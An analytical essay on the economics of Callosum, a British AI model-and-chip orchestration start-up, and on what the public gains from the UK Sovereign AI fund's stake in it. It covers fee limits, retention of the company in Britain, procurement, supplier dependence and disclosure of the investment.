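Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on one large model, and Callosum can do the same work for $300,000 in models and chips, matching the 70% saving in the August announcement. Callosum's fee has to come out of the remaining $700,000. If they split that equally, Callosum earns $350,000 and the customer's total bill falls to $650,000, a saving of 35%.

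If all model and chip prices then halve, the large model costs $500,000 and Callosum's mixture costs $150,000. The saving is still 70%, but Callosum and its customer have only $350,000 to share. The table shows how this limit on Callosum's fee changes.

| Situation | Customer's next-cheapest option | Callosum's mixture, before the fee | Highest possible fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
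| All prices halve | $500,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| All prices halve and use doubles | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Original prices, but a cheaper model and a free router would do the job for $450,000 | $450,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |

A halving of model prices is realistic. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while DigitalOcean sells the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, for $2 and $10. The price of reading input from the cache fell further, from 40 cents to 10 cents per million tokens. If the cache worked every time, the input for the 30-call kettle job would now cost about 18 cents instead of 49, a fall of 63%.

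Growing use can make up for falling token prices, as it did in Vercel's July data, where spending rose even though tokens got cheaper. If every customer's spending rose like that and Callosum kept saving the same percentage, there would be more savings to share each year.

The last row shows a more worrying problem, because growth doesn't solve it. In that case, the customer has found another way to save most of the money, so the maximum fee falls by 79% even though no price has changed.

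Large customers could run their own system instead. Suppose this takes two engineers, who together cost $600,000 a year. Callosum's fee in the example is 35% of the original bill, which reaches $600,000 when the bill is about $1.7 million a year. Customers with larger bills would save more by hiring the engineers, provided that they could cut their bills by the same 70%. Callosum may therefore have to charge its biggest customers a much lower rate.

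It would also need many customers. The invented 100-person company in the earlier example spent $30 million a year on staff. Covering that would take 86 customers paying $350,000 each, or 172 if prices halved and use didn't grow.

Reserving chips in advance adds another risk. If Callosum had reserved a year of capacity for this customer at $300,000 and prices then halved, the customer would pay $325,000 instead of $650,000. Callosum would still owe the $300,000, leaving it $25,000 instead of $350,000. Selling software that runs in the customer's own cloud account would avoid this risk, but Callosum could not then earn a margin on the chips.

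### What could protect the company

Callosum's knowledge of unusual chips is probably its best protection. The company says that adopting a new kind of chip often takes months of engineering, and the experiments with Tenstorrent's chips support the general point. A customer with a $1 million bill won't do that work for one chip, but Callosum can spread the cost over many customers. This protection lasts only while such chips are hard to use and much better value for some jobs. Their makers are working to make them easier to use.

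Data on which models and chips work well together could help too. Callosum can see from every job which steps a small model can handle. But this knowledge goes out of date as new models appear, so Callosum has to keep collecting data, and platforms with more traffic can do that faster. Callosum may do better if it concentrates on a few kinds of job, such as processing invoices, where it can learn which mistakes matter.

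The investors put most weight on neutrality. DCVC says Callosum wants to be the "Switzerland" of orchestration. Hogarth writes of a "rebel alliance" of cloud providers and chipmakers that want the market to depend less on Nvidia. These companies have reasons to help Callosum, but the same reasons lead them to help its competitors, as Rebellions did in Japan. Callosum could also find it harder to stay neutral if it bought 100 Rebellions racks or guaranteed their use, because it would have to keep them busy even when another chip suited the job better.

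Both investors compare Callosum to VMware, whose software let one server do the work of several and made companies less dependent on particular machines. The comparison leaves out two difficulties. VMware's servers used x86 processors, which all ran the same basic instructions, whereas AI chips often need separate software. Moving a program to a VMware system also didn't change what the program did, but switching to a different AI model may change the answer, so Callosum's customers have to trust its judgement of quality as well as its engineering.

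Much of Callosum's technology can also be copied. Free programs already handle caching, structured output and the division of work between prefill and decode, and the MIT researchers published the recursive method that Callosum adapted. A customer could combine these without paying Callosum, but making them work together on several kinds of chip would still take skilled people.

Finally, Callosum depends on suppliers that could raise their prices or keep their best capacity for others. OpenAI has agreed to spend tens of billions of dollars on Cerebras computing, according to SemiAnalysis, and Cerebras also works with Amazon and Nvidia. If Cerebras chips run short, a start-up with a $100 million round will have little bargaining power. Callosum could move the work to other chips, but its fastest published results came from Cerebras, so customers who paid for that speed would notice the slowdown.

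## What does the public get for its money?

The public could gain from the state's investment in Callosum in four ways: profit on the shares, a company that stays in Britain, cheaper computing for public bodies, and less dependence on any one foreign supplier. The shares give the state a claim on any profit. Nothing published about the deal secures the other three, although the government has separate tools that could help with each.

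### Profit on the shares

The state makes money if it sells its shares for more than it paid, most likely when another company buys Callosum or when Callosum lists on a stock exchange. In EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026), Michael Gaffney, a spokesman for the fund, said it wanted to make a return for the Exchequer, "and it will", though he couldn't guarantee that every company would succeed.

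By the earlier estimate, £10 million ($13.5 million) bought 2.7% of Callosum. If later funding rounds halve that stake to 1.35%, the state would need a $1 billion sale to get its £10 million back. A $10 billion sale would bring in £100 million. But the government also pays interest on its debt. At an assumed 4.5% a year, borrowing £10 million for ten years costs £15.5 million including repayment, which raises the break-even sale price to about $1.55 billion. If Callosum fails, the state loses at most the £10 million, less than 2% of the enlarged fund.

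A parliamentary committee urged the government in October to take stakes in the technology firms it funds, according to *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* (Woollacott, 2026). The committee complained that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, was failing to give taxpayers value for money.

### What would keep Callosum in Britain?

Sovereign AI describes Callosum as "built and anchored in the UK", but officials use "anchored" loosely. When Sovereign AI backed OLIX, the Cabinet Office said every startup the fund supports has its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of its talent in Britain, so any one of the four is enough. Callosum could move its headquarters and both founders to California and still count as anchored if a large proportion of its engineers stayed in London.

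A stricter contract could fix the location of the headquarters, let the fund veto a sale, or create a "golden share", which gives a government special votes however little of the company it owns. None of these appears in the announcements of the Callosum deal. Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* cover what happens if a company relocates abroad and whether the fund attaches conditions to keep companies in Britain, so officials have considered the problem. The terms Callosum agreed to are not public.

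The fund's general approach makes special powers less likely. It invests on "market terms" alongside private investors, according to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), and tells founders on its home page that "we match their terms". Private investors rarely care which country a company is based in, as long as its shares gain value.

Without special rights, a stake of about 2.7% gives the state little control. A shareholder needs more than a quarter of the votes to block a change to a British company's constitution. Venture deals often include drag-along rights, which force small shareholders to sell when a large enough majority accepts an offer.

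Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a takeover that threatens national security, or attach conditions to it, whether or not the state owns shares in the company. Narayan (2026) listed screening under the Act among the government's protections in a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah. The Act wouldn't stop Callosum from gradually doing most of its hiring in San Francisco.

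For that, the fund relies on making Britain attractive. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026), then technology secretary, promised to pay the legal fees of startups that wanted to become British companies, which Callosum already was. The fund also reimburses visa costs, but only for research and development jobs based in Britain, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. This gives Callosum a reason to put some new staff in London, but it would hardly influence founders considering an offer of several billion dollars from an American chipmaker.

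### Cheaper computing for public bodies

Public bodies would save money if they bought Callosum's software and it cut their computing bills. They could do this whether or not the state owned shares, and nobody has announced a discount for them.

The largest opportunity is a public supercomputer with several kinds of chip, on which the government plans to spend £750 million. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice seeking a site for it, the first phase is expected to open in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029/30. The design combines general-purpose AI chips from an established supplier with modules of specialised inference chips. It also needs "a software integration and coordination layer", which is close to what Callosum sells.

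The notice doesn't name Callosum or budget separately for this software. It allots £150 million to new inference hardware, £250 million to more specialised hardware later, and £350 million to established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure. But if good coordination let the machine do 10% more work, the extra capacity would be worth about £75 million, based on what the machine costs to build. That is more than seven times the fund's largest advertised cheque.

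The fund's R&D Procurement Scheme, a smaller opportunity that is already open, offers up to £100 million in contracts. One of its four initial challenges is to make public computing more efficient, including through "heterogeneous systems development". The aim is to expand capacity and lower costs for researchers and businesses, according to Public Sector Executive's *Government launches £100m AI scheme to back innovation and transform public services*. Callosum is a founding member of ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, which is helping to run that challenge.

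Most contracts will be worth £1 million to £3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), and companies keep the intellectual property they develop. The scheme pays to develop and test a product before its wider use, so a public body that liked the results would have to buy the finished product separately. Owning part of the supplier wouldn't make up for a bad price. If the body overpaid Callosum by £1 million and all of it became profit, a 2.7% stake would entitle the state to £27,000.

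### More choice, mostly among foreign suppliers

Achterberg thinks a country should make sure it doesn't depend on any single chip factory. "AI sovereignty isn't about owning a chip fab," he said in the announcement on AlbionVC's page. If software can move work freely between models and chips, no supplier controls access to AI. Hogarth likewise argues that control of AI computing is now concentrated among a few dominant suppliers.

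The argument works well for prices. Suppose a public body runs its AI on one company's chips, and switching to another's would cost £300,000 in engineering. The supplier can raise its yearly price by almost £300,000 before switching would pay for itself within a year. If Callosum's software cuts the switching cost to £10,000, the supplier can raise its price by only about that much.

The argument is weaker when a whole country cuts off supply. Cerebras, whose chips produced Callosum's fastest published results, is American, as are Nvidia, AMD and Amazon. Suppose three suppliers each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of losing all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But if all three are American and there is a 2% chance that the US government blocks their exports to Britain, the chance of losing all three is at least 2%, which is 160 times higher.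 TSMC in Taiwan also makes the most advanced AI chips for all four American companies, so software that switches between them would be little help if TSMC's factories stopped.

Models raise a similar problem, since the cheapest combination in Callosum's web-shopping test used two Chinese ones, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. But both are open-weight, so a British operator that has downloaded them can keep running them even if their developers or the Chinese government object. The operator would lose access to updates, though, and it can't easily rule out hidden faults.

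A closed American model offers no such protection. In a Lords debate on AI and national security on 16 June, a peer said President Trump had given Anthropic a deadline of less than 90 minutes, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If an American model suddenly became unavailable, a Callosum customer could switch to another quickly, provided the customer had already tested whether the replacement could do the job.

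Callosum therefore gives Britain more choice among foreign suppliers, but little domestic supply. The fund's investments in OLIX and Fractile could change that. If those companies' chips perform well, Callosum's software could make them easier to adopt, and the three investments would be worth more together than separately.

The government's aims are modest enough that this kind of choice counts towards them. Narayan told Parliament on 8 June that the fund's purpose was to increase Britain's "resilience, choice and influence", not to achieve total self-sufficiency. He was answering a question, published by Parallel Parliament, that asked for an assessment of how far the fund reduced reliance on overseas AI infrastructure. He listed the fund's aims and its deals so far but gave no assessment. Kendall's foreword to the UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* is more ambitious and rejects remaining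 "dependent on technologies developed and controlled elsewhere".

ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Cambridge policy brief, takes sovereignty to mean that Britain keeps the ability to make strategic choices about AI. Five months before the fund opened, it concluded that government policy did not yet achieve this. Callosum could help by that standard, but its customers might also come to depend on Callosum. If an American chipmaker bought the company, the software that was supposed to protect Britain from foreign suppliers would belong to one of them.

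### The Lords exchange of 1 June

Peers raised several of these issues on 1 June 2026, when the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked how the fund would reduce the public sector's dependence on large foreign cloud providers. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that it was "not designed to replace foreign cloud providers". She said it would instead support British startups, reduce strategic dependence and give the country a stake in the AI economy. The table is based on the Hansard record published by Parallel Parliament (2026).

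| Subject | What peers asked | Baroness Lloyd's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Lord Clement-Jones: when will the government reform G-Cloud, its system for buying cloud services, to match its promises to startups? | Purchases must be secure and good value, and nationality alone doesn't decide them. Work on making the government an early customer is under way. |
| Companies leaving | Lord Ranger (Conservative): what will keep companies in Britain once they need to grow? | Public computing, procurement and AI growth zones will help make Britain the best place to stay. |
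| A national model | Baroness Berger and Lord Brennan (both Labour): why isn't Britain building its own model, as other countries are? | Model development is among the fund's five priorities, but Britain should focus on areas where it can gain an advantage. |
| Cloud concentration | Lord Markham (Conservative): how will the government respond to the power of a few cloud providers? | The competition regulator is acting on Microsoft and Amazon. The fund is at an early stage, and infrastructure is a priority. |
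| Copyright | Baroness Kidron (crossbench): will the fund refuse companies that train on copyrighted work without a licence, wherever they do it? | Companies must comply with applicable UK law, including copyright law. |

Nobody mentioned Callosum, but some of the replies are relevant to it. In her answer to Lord Ranger, Lloyd listed reasons for companies to stay but no conditions requiring them to. The fund's £100 million scheme, launched in the summer, made her answer on procurement more concrete.

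The copyright answer left open what happens when a company trains a model abroad. Lloyd had been similarly general in April, writing in an answer published by Parallel Parliament that companies undergo due diligence before receiving money. Callosum mostly runs models that other companies have trained, and a rule that supported companies must obey British law doesn't clearly cover how their suppliers trained those models.

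Lord Walney, another crossbencher, asked about backing an open-source model jointly with allied countries. Lloyd couldn't give a definitive government view and said open-weight models had advantages and disadvantages for cyber security. A policy restricting open-weight models would hurt Callosum, because it can run those models on the widest range of chips.

### Should the cheque be public?

The Next Web reported that the undisclosed cheque and stake had "already drawn parliamentary attention", but didn't cite a question. The Lords exchange didn't cover either figure. The closest written questions, from 13 May, are about who approves investments and how the fund chose its managing partner. Parliament therefore appears to have asked about the fund's governance, but not about the Callosum cheque.

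The case for publishing is that taxpayers carry the risk, and Parliament can't judge whether the state got a fair price without knowing what it paid and what it received. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan promised to assess the fund's value for money by how well it grows and anchors companies, attracts private capital and strengthens the wider industry, but he gave no targets. Private capital raised for each public pound is one obvious measure, but outsiders can't calculate it for Callosum.

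The case for secrecy is strongest when the amount paid and the size of the stake would be published together. If the state disclosed that it had paid $13.5 million for a 2.7% stake, anyone could calculate a valuation of $500 million. A future investor or buyer could use that figure to argue for a lower price. Founders with plenty of other offers might refuse state money to avoid this, leaving the fund with weaker companies.

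In a $100 million round, the size of the state's investment shows what share of the new money came from the state, but not Callosum's valuation. Outsiders can work out the valuation, which investors most want to hide, from the filing Callosum must make on its new shares. That filing doesn't show how much the state paid, which is the figure taxpayers have the best reason to know. Publishing that amount would do Callosum little harm, and the British Business Bank published the amount it invested in Ineffable.

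Officials can withhold information under the Freedom of Information Act if releasing it would harm commercial interests, but they must weigh that harm against the public interest. That balance should shift towards disclosure as the deal gets older.

### Who has to stand aside?

Suzanne Ashman, the fund's managing partner, takes no part in decisions that may involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests, according to Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). She agreed the arrangements with the department's most senior civil servant. The declaration doesn't list her interests or say who decides whether one of them creates a conflict.

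The rule matters because Ashman also chairs the Investment Committee, as Narayan said in a second answer on 22 May, published by Parallel Parliament. The committee can approve investments up to a set limit and reports monthly to the boards of BTI and the wider programme. Ministers answer to Parliament for the fund and set its mission, budget and appetite for risk. They had no part in appointing Ashman, whom officials chose from more than 60 candidates after a five-stage process.

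The declaration doesn't cover the fund's chair, James Wise, who is a partner at Balderton. An active investor in that role may have to consider companies his own firm has backed or might later want to back. Balderton isn't among Callosum's named investors, and there is no evidence that Wise had a conflict in this deal or acted improperly. A published rule for the chair would let outsiders see how the fund handles such cases. This would be especially useful here because Callosum hasn't released its full list of shareholders.

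### Did Callosum need public money?

By August, Callosum could probably have done without the state's money. If the state paid £10 million (about $13.5 million), other investors supplied the remaining $86.5 million, and a company that attracts that much can usually find the rest elsewhere. In April its prospects were less certain. It had raised only $10.25 million, and the press didn't report talks about a larger round until May. The state's promise may have encouraged later investors, though none of them has said so publicly.

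Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) says "the money is the easy bit" and points to the fund's other help, such as computing time and visas. The fund also wants its backing to signal to private investors that there is a public-sector market for the companies it backs. According to Tech.eu, Wise told the launch audience that even a small cheque could change a company's course and that the fund would introduce founders to larger investors and to the British Business Bank.

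As evidence, the fund cites a programme run by the public agency Innovate UK, in which £100 million of grants was followed by more than £1.25 billion of private investment, or more than £12.50 for each public pound. The ratio of private to public money in Callosum's round would be about 6.4 to one if the state paid £10 million and nearly 14 to one if it paid £5 million. These ratios don't show how much private investors would have invested without the public money. Innovate UK's programme gives grants to companies that private investors are already backing, so much of the private investment might have come without the grants.

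The state might still want shares in a company that doesn't need its money. The law firm Travers Smith, in *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, sees the influence of the economist Mariana Mazzucato on Labour's policy. She argues that governments often pay for the risky early stages of new technology and should share in the rewards. British universities trained Callosum's founders, and ARIA is funding some of the company's research, so the argument fits Callosum quite well.

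But the fund's aims conflict. Private investors already want the companies most likely to make a profit, while public money makes the most difference to companies they turn down. Because the fund invests alongside private investors on market terms, it tends to back companies they already want. Its strongest evidence of having made a difference to Callosum would then be the other help it offers, and neither side has said how much of that help Callosum has used.
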